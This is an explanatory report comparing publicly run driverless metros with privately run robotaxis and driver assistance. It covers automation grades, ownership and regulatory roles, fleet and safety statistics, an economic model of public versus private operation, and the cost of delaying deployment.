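# Public and private operators of automation and their safety records

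## Who runs driverless trains and cars

The first automated metro opened in 1981, and public bodies own most such lines. A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself within a set area, with no human driver. Robotaxis are much newer than automated metros, and private companies run nearly all of them. Carmakers also sell driver assistance, which steers and brakes, but the human driver must supervise it and remains responsible.

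Driverless metros have had few serious accidents in more than forty years. Robotaxis and driver assistance have a shorter record, and its interpretation is disputed. One possible explanation for the difference is public ownership, since a city answers to voters and has no investors pressing it to launch. Another is the incentives of private firms, which may push them to hurry or may give them the strongest reason of anyone to avoid crashes. The track may also explain the difference, because metro trains, unlike cars, run where nothing else is allowed to go. The argument is now relevant outside transport too, because governments face a similar choice over who should deploy advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their likely successors.

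### Grades and levels of automation

Rail engineers rank trains by Grade of Automation (GoA), on a five-step scale from GoA0 to GoA4. At GoA0, a driver runs the train by sight with no automation. London has examples of the next three grades. On the Bakerloo line (GoA1), a driver starts and stops the train by hand and works the doors, but a protection system brakes the train if it passes a red signal. On the Victoria line (GoA2), the train runs itself between stations, while a driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and takes over when something fails. On the Docklands Light Railway (GoA3), trains cannot run safely without an attendant aboard to handle emergencies. GoA4 trains, such as those on Vancouver's SkyTrain, can run with no staff aboard, though some operators still provide staff to help passengers.

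A train's grade of automation describes what people on the train still have to do. The automation relies on two systems. Automatic train operation starts, drives and stops the train, while automatic train protection keeps trains apart and brakes them if they exceed their permitted speed or distance.

The usual scale for car automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 0 car may warn the driver but does not drive. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves steering to the driver, is Level 1. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed under constant human supervision; Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is the most relevant example here. Level 3 systems drive in limited conditions but can prompt the human to take over. In 2023 California approved one from Mercedes-Benz for certain highways.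 A Level 4 car needs no human to take over within its "operational design domain", the places, roads and weather its developer intends it for. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis. A Level 5 car, which nobody sells, would be able to drive anywhere a person could.

Much of the argument about blame depends on the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3, because below Level 3 the human is the driver. Product names do not always reflect that distinction. *Regulating Robotaxis*, by the American law professors Smith and Wansley, calls Tesla's system automated driving "in aspiration but not in function" and notes that Tesla itself tells regulators it is driver assistance. In early 2026 the cars in Tesla's "robotaxi" service in Austin generally still carried an employee who could intervene. Miles driven with such an employee aboard are not rider-only miles,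 the term for distance a robotaxi covers with no human driver or safety operator in the car.

Driverless cars still rely on human workers. Remote staff suggest a path when a robotaxi gets stuck, talk to passengers and deal with the police. Smith and Wansley report that in late 2023 the cars of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, needed remote help every four to five miles, and that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

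### Owner, operator, manufacturer, regulator

Four parties share responsibility for a driverless service. The owner holds the assets. The operator runs the service day to day, sometimes for a public owner under an operating contract, usually with a fixed term and fee. The manufacturer, which may be several firms, designs and builds the vehicle and its automation. The regulator, a public authority, sets safety rules, investigates failures and presses for corrections. One body can fill several of these roles.

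| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Manufacturer | Safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-owned, city-run metro (Nuremberg U2 and U3) | The city | VAG, the city's transport company | Outside suppliers, chiefly Siemens | Bavarian state authority |
| City-owned metro run by a contractor (Docklands Light Railway) | Transport for London | KeolisAmey, under an operating contract | Outside suppliers | Britain's Office of Rail and Road |
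| Mixed public-private company (Hong Kong's South Island line) | MTR Corporation, a listed company with the government as majority shareholder | MTR Corporation | Outside suppliers | A Hong Kong government department |
| Private mining railway (Rio Tinto, Western Australia) | Rio Tinto | Rio Tinto | Outside suppliers | Australia's national rail safety regulator |
| Company-run robotaxi (Waymo) | Waymo | Waymo, with Uber running depots in some cities | Carmakers for the base car, Waymo for the driving system | Federal and state agencies |
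| Car sold to a consumer (Tesla) | The buyer | The driver | Tesla | Federal and state agencies |

Private firms build the automation in all of these arrangements, including the most public one, but the arrangements differ in how separate the builder is from the operator. Nuremberg bought its system from a supplier and could write conditions into the purchase. Waymo buys cars from firms such as Jaguar, Zeekr and Hyundai, fits its own driving system and runs the service, so it judges its own product. Under self-certification in the United States, a maker declares that its vehicle meets federal standards without the regulator's prior approval, and the regulator acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. European authorities check vehicles before they go on sale.

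Public and private roles also overlap. Keolis, a partner in the firm that runs the Docklands trains, belongs mostly to SNCF, the French state railway, so a foreign state has an indirect stake in the operator of a London line run under a private-sector-style contract. In China, the robotaxi company Pony.ai developed its current models with BAIC, GAC and Toyota, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The city governments of Beijing and Guangzhou control BAIC and GAC. Pony.ai does not have to own the cars itself; *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes partners who take delivery of the vehicles and then pay licence fees and a share of the operating revenue. In September 2025 Waymo and the transit-software firm Via announced that they would supply robotaxis for public transport, starting in Arizona. *Automated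 Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025) lists this arrangement among the sector's developments. A town that buys rides this way is much more like a city that hires a metro contractor than a city where Waymo operates on its own initiative.

Comparing public metros with private robotaxis therefore helps state the puzzle but is too coarse to solve it. The definition of a metro also confounds the comparison. UITP, the International Association of Public Transport, counts a system as a metro only if it runs on an exclusive right-of-way, so anyone who compares metros with robotaxis is also comparing closed track with open streets, regardless of who owns them.

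Disputes about driverless trains and cars are easier to assess once it is clear whether they concern the owner, operator, manufacturer or regulator. Arguments about whether public bodies automate more carefully than private companies concern the owner. A comparison of safety under contractors and public staff concerns the operator, and is fair only if the owner and equipment stay the same. Software faults and recalls trace back to the manufacturer. Disputes over driver assistance are about how much responsibility the manufacturer can leave with the driver, who operates the car but did not design it. The regulator oversees proof of safety before service, while the owner, operator or manufacturer may have to pay after an accident. The track affects the work of all four, and a private mining company can have a protected one as easily as a city can.

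### The size of the two sectors

*Global Metro Figures 2024* (UITP, 2025) counts 2,279 km of GoA4 metro line in 60 urban areas at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. In 2000 there were 205 km in 13 urban areas. Growth has been fastest recently, with the length rising by 75% between 2020 and 2023, and two thirds of the total length is now in the Asia-Pacific region. Shanghai had the longest automated network, at 174 km. The total excludes six automated lines that have since opened in Riyadh. UITP sorts the lines by region and length, not by owner, so the statement that most are public is based on knowledge of individual systems rather than a census.

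Much of the safety record of driverless metros comes from recently opened lines. Rare failures have had little time to occur on a line that opened in 2022, and the forty-year history that people cite comes from a few early systems.

Robotaxi figures go out of date within months. In February 2026 Waymo offered commercial service in six American cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that it was open to the public in 14 by 2 September, and in October *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gave a total of 15 metropolitan areas and 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. *4 Millionen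 Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Those three cities have roughly two thirds of the fleet, so Waymo's safety record largely reflects driving there.

Among the Chinese companies, Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), citing the company's results, reports that Baidu's Apollo Go had a "footprint" of 30 cities by October and had driven more than 390 million km. That footprint appears to include cities where Apollo Go is still testing, such as London and Hong Kong, so it is not comparable with Waymo's 15. The latest fleet size Young and colleagues give for Apollo Go is 1,000 vehicles, in early 2025. Together the four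 companies have perhaps ten thousand cars.

That is closer to the metro figure than one might expect. UITP counted about 159,000 metro carriages worldwide in 2023, of which 9%, or some 14,000, were automated. The larger difference is in ridership. If the automated carriages are as busy as the average one, they carry about five billion passenger trips a year. Waymo aims to provide a million trips a week by the end of 2026, which would be 52 million a year, or about one hundredth as many.

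### What a safety record measures

A safety record consists of events, their severity, and exposure. The events are whatever someone decided to count, such as collisions, derailments, injuries, or deaths. Severity matters because a scraped bumper and a fatal crash each count as one event. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the events could have happened. It is the denominator of the rate and is commonly measured in vehicle-miles (or kilometres), passenger-kilometres, or hours of travel.

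The choice of denominator can reverse a safety ranking. In a hypothetical city with one driverless metro line and one robotaxi fleet, the trains average 200 passengers and 40 km/h over a year. The cars average 0.8 passengers, including the time they run empty, and 20 km/h.

| One invented year | Metro line | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Injury events | 10 | 20 |
| Vehicle-km (each train counts once) | 5 million | 50 million |
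| Passenger-km | 1,000 million | 40 million |
| Passenger-hours | 25 million | 2 million |
| Events per million vehicle-km | 2 | 0.4 |
| Events per million passenger-km | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Events per million passenger-hours | 0.4 | 10 |

The robotaxis look five times safer than the metro per vehicle-kilometre, but the metro looks fifty times safer per passenger-kilometre and twenty-five times safer per passenger-hour. The ranking per vehicle-kilometre also depends on what counts as a vehicle. If each train has six carriages and the analyst counts carriages instead of trains, the metro's rate falls from 2 to 0.33, which is below the robotaxis' rate.

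Each of these rates suits a different purpose. Risk per passenger-kilometre is useful for someone choosing how to cross the city, while risk per vehicle-kilometre is more useful for a pedestrian, because an empty car can hit people too. Smith and Wansley cite data showing that Waymo's cars in San Francisco drive without passengers more than 40% of the time. This empty driving should be counted when comparing Waymo with human drivers on the same streets, but including it understates the risk to riders, since no rider was in the car to be hurt.

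American robotaxi companies have had to report crashes to the federal regulator since 2021, though some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of property damage have been exempt since 2025. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers therefore requires a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads, adjusted for unreported crashes. This estimate is more reliable for crashes that cause serious injuries than for those that cause only minor damage.

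Deaths are hard to compare because fatal crashes are rare. Americans have a little over one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive, and Waymo had covered about 200 million miles by February 2026. Over that distance, average human drivers would be expected to have two or three fatal crashes, with a little less than a one in ten chance of having none. Smith and Wansley conclude that it is too early to say anything about fatal crashes, and the arithmetic supports that conclusion at that mileage. Waymo's mileage is growing quickly, so this particular limit should ease.

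Serious accidents on driverless metros are fairly easy to list because they make the news and lead to inquiry reports, but exposure, meaning how far trains and passengers travel, is hard to find. UITP collected figures for passenger-kilometres, carriage-kilometres and vehicle-kilometres but judged the coverage too limited even to compare regions. A worldwide accident rate for driverless metros therefore has to use either an estimate of distance travelled or kilometres of line and years of service, which do not account for how many trains ran or how full they were.

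## The case that public operation made automation careful

The argument that public ownership made metros careful rests on the different incentives of officials and executives, and does not require officials to be more conscientious. If a city opens a driverless line six months early, no investor profits and no rival loses customers, since nobody else will build a second metro under the same streets. If a train then kills someone, the mayor, the transport minister and the head of the operating company have to explain it to voters and to unions that may have opposed the project. A robotaxi company also suffers after a crash, but it has more to gain from launching early because its investors are waiting and competitors are launching in the same cities.

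Cities also expect to run the trains they buy for decades, so they have good reason to find a train's faults before accepting it. Lille's first driverless trains entered service in 1983, and Rollingstock World reports that their replacements have only recently started running. When Nuremberg ordered newer trains for manual driving, Siemens left space for automation equipment and designed a driver's cab that workshops can later remove, according to Siemens Mobility's *U-Bahn Nürnberg*.

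Political accountability only works on things that voters notice. *The case for 'public' transport in the age of automated mobility* (Docherty, Stone and Curtis, 2022) compares the public side of transport to an iceberg, because politicians see the cost and reliability of everyday travel but not the effects on the wider economy and on shared city life. Voters would notice a fatal metro crash but not how thoroughly the system had been tested, so officials may fear a crash without knowing whether they have tested enough to prevent one. Voters also notice late openings, which gives officials a reason to hurry.

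### How the first driverless lines opened

Kobe's Port Island line opened on 5 February 1981, according to *神戸市交通局100年史*, the Kobe City Transportation Bureau's centenary history. Osaka opened a similar line the same year. *Realisation of unmanned operation of urban public transportation system*, a citation from Japan's Institute of Electrical Engineers, records that the builders drew up design standards specifically for running without crew. They enabled a central control room to supervise every train, detect abnormal conditions and intervene remotely. Later lines in Japan and abroad kept that basic design. Japan also led the hazard analysis behind IEC 62267, the 2009 international safety standard for automated urban rail.

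In Lille, two public bodies decided in 1970 that they needed small, frequent trains that could carry about 6,000 passengers an hour in each direction. They held a competition and chose the French firm Matra in February 1972. A prototype programme with two vehicles on a 1.7 km test track ran from 1971 to 1975 and cost 45 million francs. Final authorisation came in December 1976. *Interim Assessment of the VAL Automated Guideway Transit System* (Anagnostopoulos, 1981) evaluated the first two production vehicles for the American government in August 1980. The tests covered emergency braking, collision avoidance, excess speed and station safety. Matra and its subcontractors ran the tests, and Matra supplied most of the technical description. More integration and qualification tests followed, and the line opened in April 1983, thirteen years after the public bodies set the requirement.

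RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, opened its first driverless line, Line 14, in 1998. The line was new, so RATP could design the stations and trains for unattended running. RATP did not begin studying the conversion of an old line until January 2003. Churchill (2012) explains in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* that RATP then took the specifications for Line 1's automation from Line 14 and added two functions. Churchill had managed Line 14 before directing the Line 1 project.

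Nuremberg tried a new approach, running driverless trains and trains with drivers on the same track. Its new U3 line would share a tunnel with the U2, and the city would later convert the U2 to driverless trains too. *Aus SMARAGT wird RUBIN* (Schwarz, 2005) describes months of night-time test runs in 2005. The city had planned to open the U3 in time for the football World Cup in June 2006, but that March Siemens, the supplier, announced that it needed another 12 to 15 months for development and testing (Baker, 2006, *Germany's automated metro project delayed*).

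VAG, Nuremberg's transport company, ran a six-week trial operation before the supervisory authority approved the driverless line. Approval came on 30 April 2008, and the first passengers rode on 4 May, according to Railway Gazette's *Driverless operations start in Nürnberg*.

VAG put service staff on every U3 train at first. Müller (2009), then VAG's managing director, writes in *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around* that the software sometimes failed to register that a door had closed, and that staff could usually deal with door problems before passengers noticed. Controllers also had to set some routes by hand until engineers found the cause. These faults were minor, but they appeared after years of development and testing.

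Tests on the U2 began in August 2008. They ran on up to five nights a week between 1 and 4 a.m., with VAG operators aboard to intervene. The line's first driverless trains carried passengers nearly fourteen months later, on 28 September 2009. Railway Gazette reported that four of the eight trains in service were automatic and that VAG planned to convert the rest by 2 January 2010.

Nuremberg used sensors instead of platform doors. The sensors trigger the safety systems if somebody gets onto the track. About 85 former drivers and workshop employees retrained for a new customer service job in the stations and on the trains. Their training included driving a stranded train off the line.

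Paris Line 1 was a harder conversion because it was the city's oldest and busiest line, with about 750,000 passengers a day. RATP started with the platform doors. It tried three types on Line 13 in early 2006, fitted the first doors at a working Line 1 station in March 2009 and finished at Bastille in April 2011. Trains with drivers used the doors first, so RATP had more than two and a half years' experience with them before a driverless train carried passengers on the line.

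RATP did much of the integration testing on a test track at Valenciennes. In July 2011 it began running empty automatic trains between the ordinary trains on Line 1 during the day. Rail Engineer describes this as part of a safety certification that involved Certifer, a French railway certification agency. Eight automatic trains entered passenger service on 3 November. UITP's *Full automation of line 1 of the Paris Métro, a service project* (2010) had given June as the planned date. Automatic trains and trains with drivers then shared the line for fifteen months, until 16 February 2013, when the line became fully automatic according to RATP's *Metro line 1*.

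To remove the driver, RATP had to identify everything the driver did for safety. On a curved platform, for example, a passenger can get stuck between the train and the closed platform doors, and a driver would check for this before leaving. RATP fitted emergency release bars on the track side where the gap was large, and added laser sensors at some very large gaps, such as those at Bastille. Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues (2012), in *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line*, count more than 165 risks that the project resolved. RATP's main options for Line 1's drivers, of whom there were around 250, were a move to another line, retraining for more senior work in the control centre and stations, or, for older drivers, retirement after the conversion.

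UITP's *Trial Runs Criteria for Automated Metro Lines* (2015) describes what operators came to regard as good practice. During a trial run, the operator works the full timetable without passengers and rehearses breakdowns and emergencies, some of them with the emergency services and actors playing passengers. An independent board then decides whether to license the service. UITP recommends a trial run of at least three months for a new line and one to three months for an extension. Paris ran its empty daytime trains for almost four months. Nuremberg's trial run lasted six weeks, less than UITP recommends for a new line, but it followed much longer testing by Siemens.

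### The Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model

An influential economic model gives a reason to expect less care from a private operator. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a contractor, using prisons as the main example.

If a contract could specify everything that mattered, the choice between a public and a private manager would make no difference, because either would have to follow the contract. Real contracts have gaps, and Hart and colleagues call the right to decide what happens in them "residual control". It belongs to the owner of the facility, or to a company that holds the right to run it for a fixed term. By this definition, a metro contractor has residual control during its operating contract even if the city owns the tracks and trains.

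The manager in the model can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality. Cost-cutting effort, *e*, saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*. On a metro this could mean thinner maintenance or fewer emergency rehearsals. Quality effort, *i*, produces an improvement worth *β(i)* after subtracting the cost of making it. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. Both sides can observe all this, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract cannot cover it.

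A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. A quality improvement earns the contractor nothing until the government agrees to pay for it, and in the model they split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and so has to bargain over the saving minus the harm the cut does. The government could also replace the manager, losing a share *λ* of the gains, so the manager's bargaining share is *λ*/2.

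Each party keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in just what it costs. With a prime (′) marking the return on one more unit of effort, the conditions are:

- Best for society: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1
- Private contractor: c′(e) = 1 and ½ β′(i) = 1
- Public manager: (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2) β′(i) = 1

The contractor cuts too far because its condition omits the marginal harm, b′(e). To illustrate by how much with invented figures, suppose that, in thousands of euros, c(e) = 24√e, b(e) = e, β(i) = 12√i and λ = 2/3.

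| | Best for society | Contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting effort, e | 36 | 144 | 9 |
| Saving, c(e) | 144 | 288 | 72 |
| Harm to quality, b(e) | 36 | 144 | 9 |
| Quality effort, i | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Quality gain, β(i) | 72 | 36 | 24 |
| Net gain after effort costs | 108 | 27 | 74 |

The best level of cost-cutting effort for society is 36 units. Going on to 144 takes another 108 units of effort and saves the contractor another 144, so the contractor gains 36 while the public loses another 108 in quality. The city could bargain for a lower fee at the start, but this wouldn't help, because under any fixed fee the contractor still keeps each further saving.

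The public manager does better overall in this example, but does too little to cut costs or improve quality. The manager stops cutting costs at 9 units, when 36 would be best, and puts even less effort into quality than the contractor does. If quality improvements were worth three times as much, the contractor would come out slightly ahead, by 243 to 234. Hart and colleagues find that public provision is clearly better only when cost cutting does a lot of damage and either quality innovation matters little or public managers are hard to replace. Automation fits this condition poorly because it is itself a large innovation. A public operator with weak incentives might avoid bad shortcuts but also be slow to adopt a system that is safer than human drivers.

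The advantage of public provision also shrinks when a contract can prevent the harm. If a contract could prevent it here without reducing the savings, the contractor would produce a net gain of 171, compared with the public manager's 100. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because a government can write performance requirements and test against them. The same reasoning supports Nuremberg's purchase of trains from Siemens, because a city can test whether a train stops where it should. It is harder to specify how alert control room staff should be on an ordinary day, so the model fits private manufacture combined with public operation rather well.

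The risk of losing customers also constrains private firms. Hart and colleagues show that if customers buy directly, can judge quality and can choose among perfectly competitive suppliers, private firms have exactly the right incentives, because any harm to quality lowers the price they can charge. They are more optimistic about this for schools than for hospitals, where patients often cannot tell that someone has skimped on their care. Metro passengers can rarely switch to a competing metro. Robotaxi riders may be able to switch to another app, but they can't judge the risk of a rare crash from a few smooth rides, and pedestrians share that risk without being customers.

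The basic model also assumes a government that acts in the public interest. Hart and colleagues drop this assumption and find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, because it brings them larger bribes, while politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little. In the second case, quality may even be too high for what it costs. Hart and colleagues suggest this may have been true of some European state airlines.

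Their evidence on actual services was thin. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the state's evaluators gave the difference little weight because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. The model is best read as a reason to expect private operators to cut corners under certain conditions. Testing whether transport operators do so requires studies that compare safety under different owners.

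### Unions, budgets and slow procurement

Even if all the dates above are correct, they may not show concern for safety, because public projects are often slow for other reasons.

Procurement accounts for much of the time in Nuremberg. The council decided to expand the metro in 1994, and VAG awarded the contract in December 2001. According to KOINNO's *Prüfung und Beschaffung einer vollautomatischen U-Bahn durch die VAG Verkehrs-Aktiengesellschaft Nürnberg*, a case study for Germany's economy ministry, the only valid bid did not meet the tender conditions. VAG cancelled the tender and negotiated with that bidder through 20 rounds, but this process did not make the trains safer. Lille's more recent delay was not a result of caution either. The city hired Alstom in 2012 to supply new trains and replace the control system, and the trains arrived about ten years late. Alstom blamed software problems,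 among other things, and paid more than €50 million in compensation.

Money also influenced the timing, but it was not always a reason to delay. RATP chose Line 1 partly because nearly all of its equipment needed replacing anyway; some of the signalling dated from 1956. Much of the work then took years because crews had only about three hours a night when no trains were running. But RATP had financed the conversion itself and had until 2039 to recover the cost from operating savings. It expected automation to cut the cost of each carriage-kilometre by 30%. Railway Technology likewise lists lower operating costs among Nuremberg's motives. A public operator can therefore gain from an early launch even though it has no shareholders to please, because every month of delay postpones the savings.

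The unions had real power in Paris. Fourtune and colleagues write that RATP would decide on the scheme "only if and only when social issues were solved", and RATP signed agreements with the unions on jobs and careers in 2004 and 2007. These agreements can explain why the project needed years of preparation, but not why engineers ran working trains without passengers. The staff aboard Nuremberg's U3 are a more ambiguous case, because their posts gave displaced drivers work and also gave VAG someone on the spot when a door failed.

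Procurement, budgets and labour negotiations explain much of why the trains took years to get working. Concern for safety is a more natural explanation for the months of trials that followed in both cities, because running empty trains costs money and delays the savings.

It is less clear that this concern came from public ownership. Both operators needed outside approval before they could carry passengers without drivers, and a private operator would presumably have needed it too. No privately run Line 1 exists for comparison. Much of the detail also comes from the people in charge, who had strong reasons to present their projects as careful and successful. RATP says in its history of the line that automation caused no disruption to operations, whereas Clearsy (2020) describes recurring closures of whole sections, for example on Sunday mornings, over periods of up to several months.

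Nuremberg gave up a politically attractive chance to open the line in time for the World Cup, which is probably the best evidence that a public owner will accept delay. But Siemens, a private company, announced that it needed more time, and the city could hardly have opened the line without the company.

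## The case for private firms, competition and liability

The delay that Siemens announced in Nuremberg is also consistent with the opposite view, that a private company with a valuable reputation has the strongest reason of anyone to be careful. Siemens sells metro automation to other cities too, so a crash would probably have cost it far more than the late delivery did.

A city's transport company usually survives its accidents. Its managers may lose their jobs after a fatal crash, but the trains run again and public money helps pay the damages. A robotaxi company can go out of business after one bad crash, because it can lose the permits, insurance, riders' trust and investor funding it depends on through years of losses. Smith and Wansley recount that Cruise misled reporters and regulators about a 2023 incident. General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business about a year after the incident.

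Private companies can also spend heavily on improvement. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it had raised $16 billion. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Few city governments could justify such losses to voters. Smith and Wansley suggest that even the tens of billions of dollars investors have put into automated driving may be too little from society's point of view. The federal regulator puts the social cost of American road crashes at about $1.37 trillion a year, so a system only modestly safer than human drivers would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

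The money goes further because every car in a company's fleet has, in effect, the same driver. After a crash, engineers can change the software and update the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. But Smith and Wansley note that a fix can introduce new errors, so a company that finds a fault has to decide whether to update at once or restrict the cars while it tests the fix.

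### How Waymo opens a new city

Waymo is the best example of a private company behaving as this argument predicts. In a new city, it starts with a trained specialist behind the wheel. It then removes the specialist but carries only its own employees, and later admits the public. In July 2026 Waymo announced that San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver were about to reach the employees-only stage. Houston and Dallas were further along, having opened in February to people on an interest list. Waymo had carried more than 100,000 riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas before it opened the app to everyone in August.

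Testing goes through similar stages for a new vehicle or type of road. Waymo's first Hyundai cars started with specialists aboard, even though it had years of experience with its Jaguars. In Dallas, it planned to test on freeways without a specialist before taking riders on them.

The interest-list period in Texas lasted about six months, longer than the final trials of the Nuremberg and Paris metros, which took place on closed track without passengers. But Waymo tests among pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part, so the quality of its checks before each stage matters more.

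Waymo first set out those checks in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), before it launched its driverless service in Phoenix. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which permits some crashes. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company reviews its readiness before it makes safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or adopts new vehicles.

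*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account and lists twelve criteria. Several check the engineers' work, such as whether they have analysed the known hazards and whether each software requirement has passed its test. Others predict how the car will behave, covering traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, rare but severe crashes, and cars that stop and block the road.

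One criterion covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out in front of the robotaxi. Engineers simulate many of these conflicts and compare the outcomes with those of a reference driver. One reference is a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger, a higher standard than the average motorist. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs the candidate software through scenarios chosen for the intended area and counts collisions and serious injuries. Another criterion is the predicted number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. Engineers combine real collisions with simulations of how near misses might have ended, and compare the result with a human benchmark.

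The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board approves the release and decides how to introduce it. It can cap the total mileage, divide the miles between cities and spread the rollout over time. A cap is useful because nobody knows the true crash rate of new software. In a hypothetical case where engineers estimated between 0.01 and 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, a cap of 5 million miles would limit the expected number to 0.5 even at the higher rate.

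Outsiders can see this procedure but cannot tell how strict it is. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The board uses judgement to weigh the twelve results, and no criterion has formal priority, though the paper notes that single events have blocked deployments in the past. Everyone in the chain of approval works for Waymo, whereas UITP recommends an independent board for metros.

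Two outside checks make up for some of this. California requires permission for parts of the service. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked the state's utilities commission to approve a new passenger safety plan for its expanded operating domain. Waymo also publishes its crash rates, with a list of the federal crash reports behind them, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. If the board had been approving unsafe software for years, the injury figures should show it by now.

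### What a delay costs

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road means that people are hurt in crashes the robotaxis would have avoided. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compares allowing the sale of automated cars when they are slightly safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

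RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example of early introduction and one of late introduction. In the early case, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They improve with experience, become about 90% safer by 2035, and cover 80% of American miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late case, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most.

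Much of the gap comes from adoption. The early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones go on sale, but by the time the late ones go on sale, people have had 20 years to start buying the early ones. The result also depends on cars learning mainly by driving on public roads, because a company that could improve as fast in simulation would lose less by waiting. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than caution would. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and says this did not influence the work.

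Neither scenario has happened. Nobody sold such cars to consumers in 2020. Waymo started carrying passengers in driverless cars around then, but in small numbers, and its record so far is much better than a 10% improvement. Its success therefore doesn't test the policy of accepting cars that are barely safer than human drivers.

Waymo's figures can be used to estimate the harm a delay would cause today. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles, up to June 2026, than expected from its human benchmark. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of 3.1. Waymo says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. At that rate, stopping the service for a year would mean about 645 more injury crashes, including about 42 that cause serious injury or death.

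This is a small number in a country where road crashes injure about 2.4 million people a year. Delaying the company's growth would have a larger effect. Suppose a new rule froze the fleet at its present size for a year, after which Waymo expanded it fivefold, as it plans to do by the end of 2027. If mileage rose in proportion to the fleet, the year's delay would eventually result in about 2,600 injury crashes that the larger fleet would have avoided.

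All these figures assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Uber drivers travel empty between rides too, so a robotaxi trip that replaces an Uber trip may replace some empty miles. A trip that replaces a drive in someone's own car usually replaces no empty miles, and one that replaces a walk or a train journey removes no human driving from the road. The table shows how much this changes the loss from stopping for a year.

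| Human-driven miles replaced by each robotaxi mile | Human injury crashes avoided | Robotaxi injury crashes added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 139 | 645 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 139 | 253 |
| 0.25 | 196 | 139 | 57 |
| About 0.18 | 139 | 139 | 0 |

The benefit shrinks quickly, but it disappears only if more than four fifths of the miles replace no human driving. An overestimate of the human crash rate would reduce the benefit in the same way. If human drivers on those streets crashed half as often as Waymo estimates, the net reduction would again be 253.

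A delay might also bring improvements such as better software, but at present mileage even a perfect robotaxi would avoid only the remaining 139 crashes a year. If a year's stoppage made the cars perfect, they would need more than four and a half years to make up for the 645 crashes the stoppage had caused, or nearly two years under the table's second row. It is therefore hard to justify pausing Waymo's existing service to wait for ordinary improvements.

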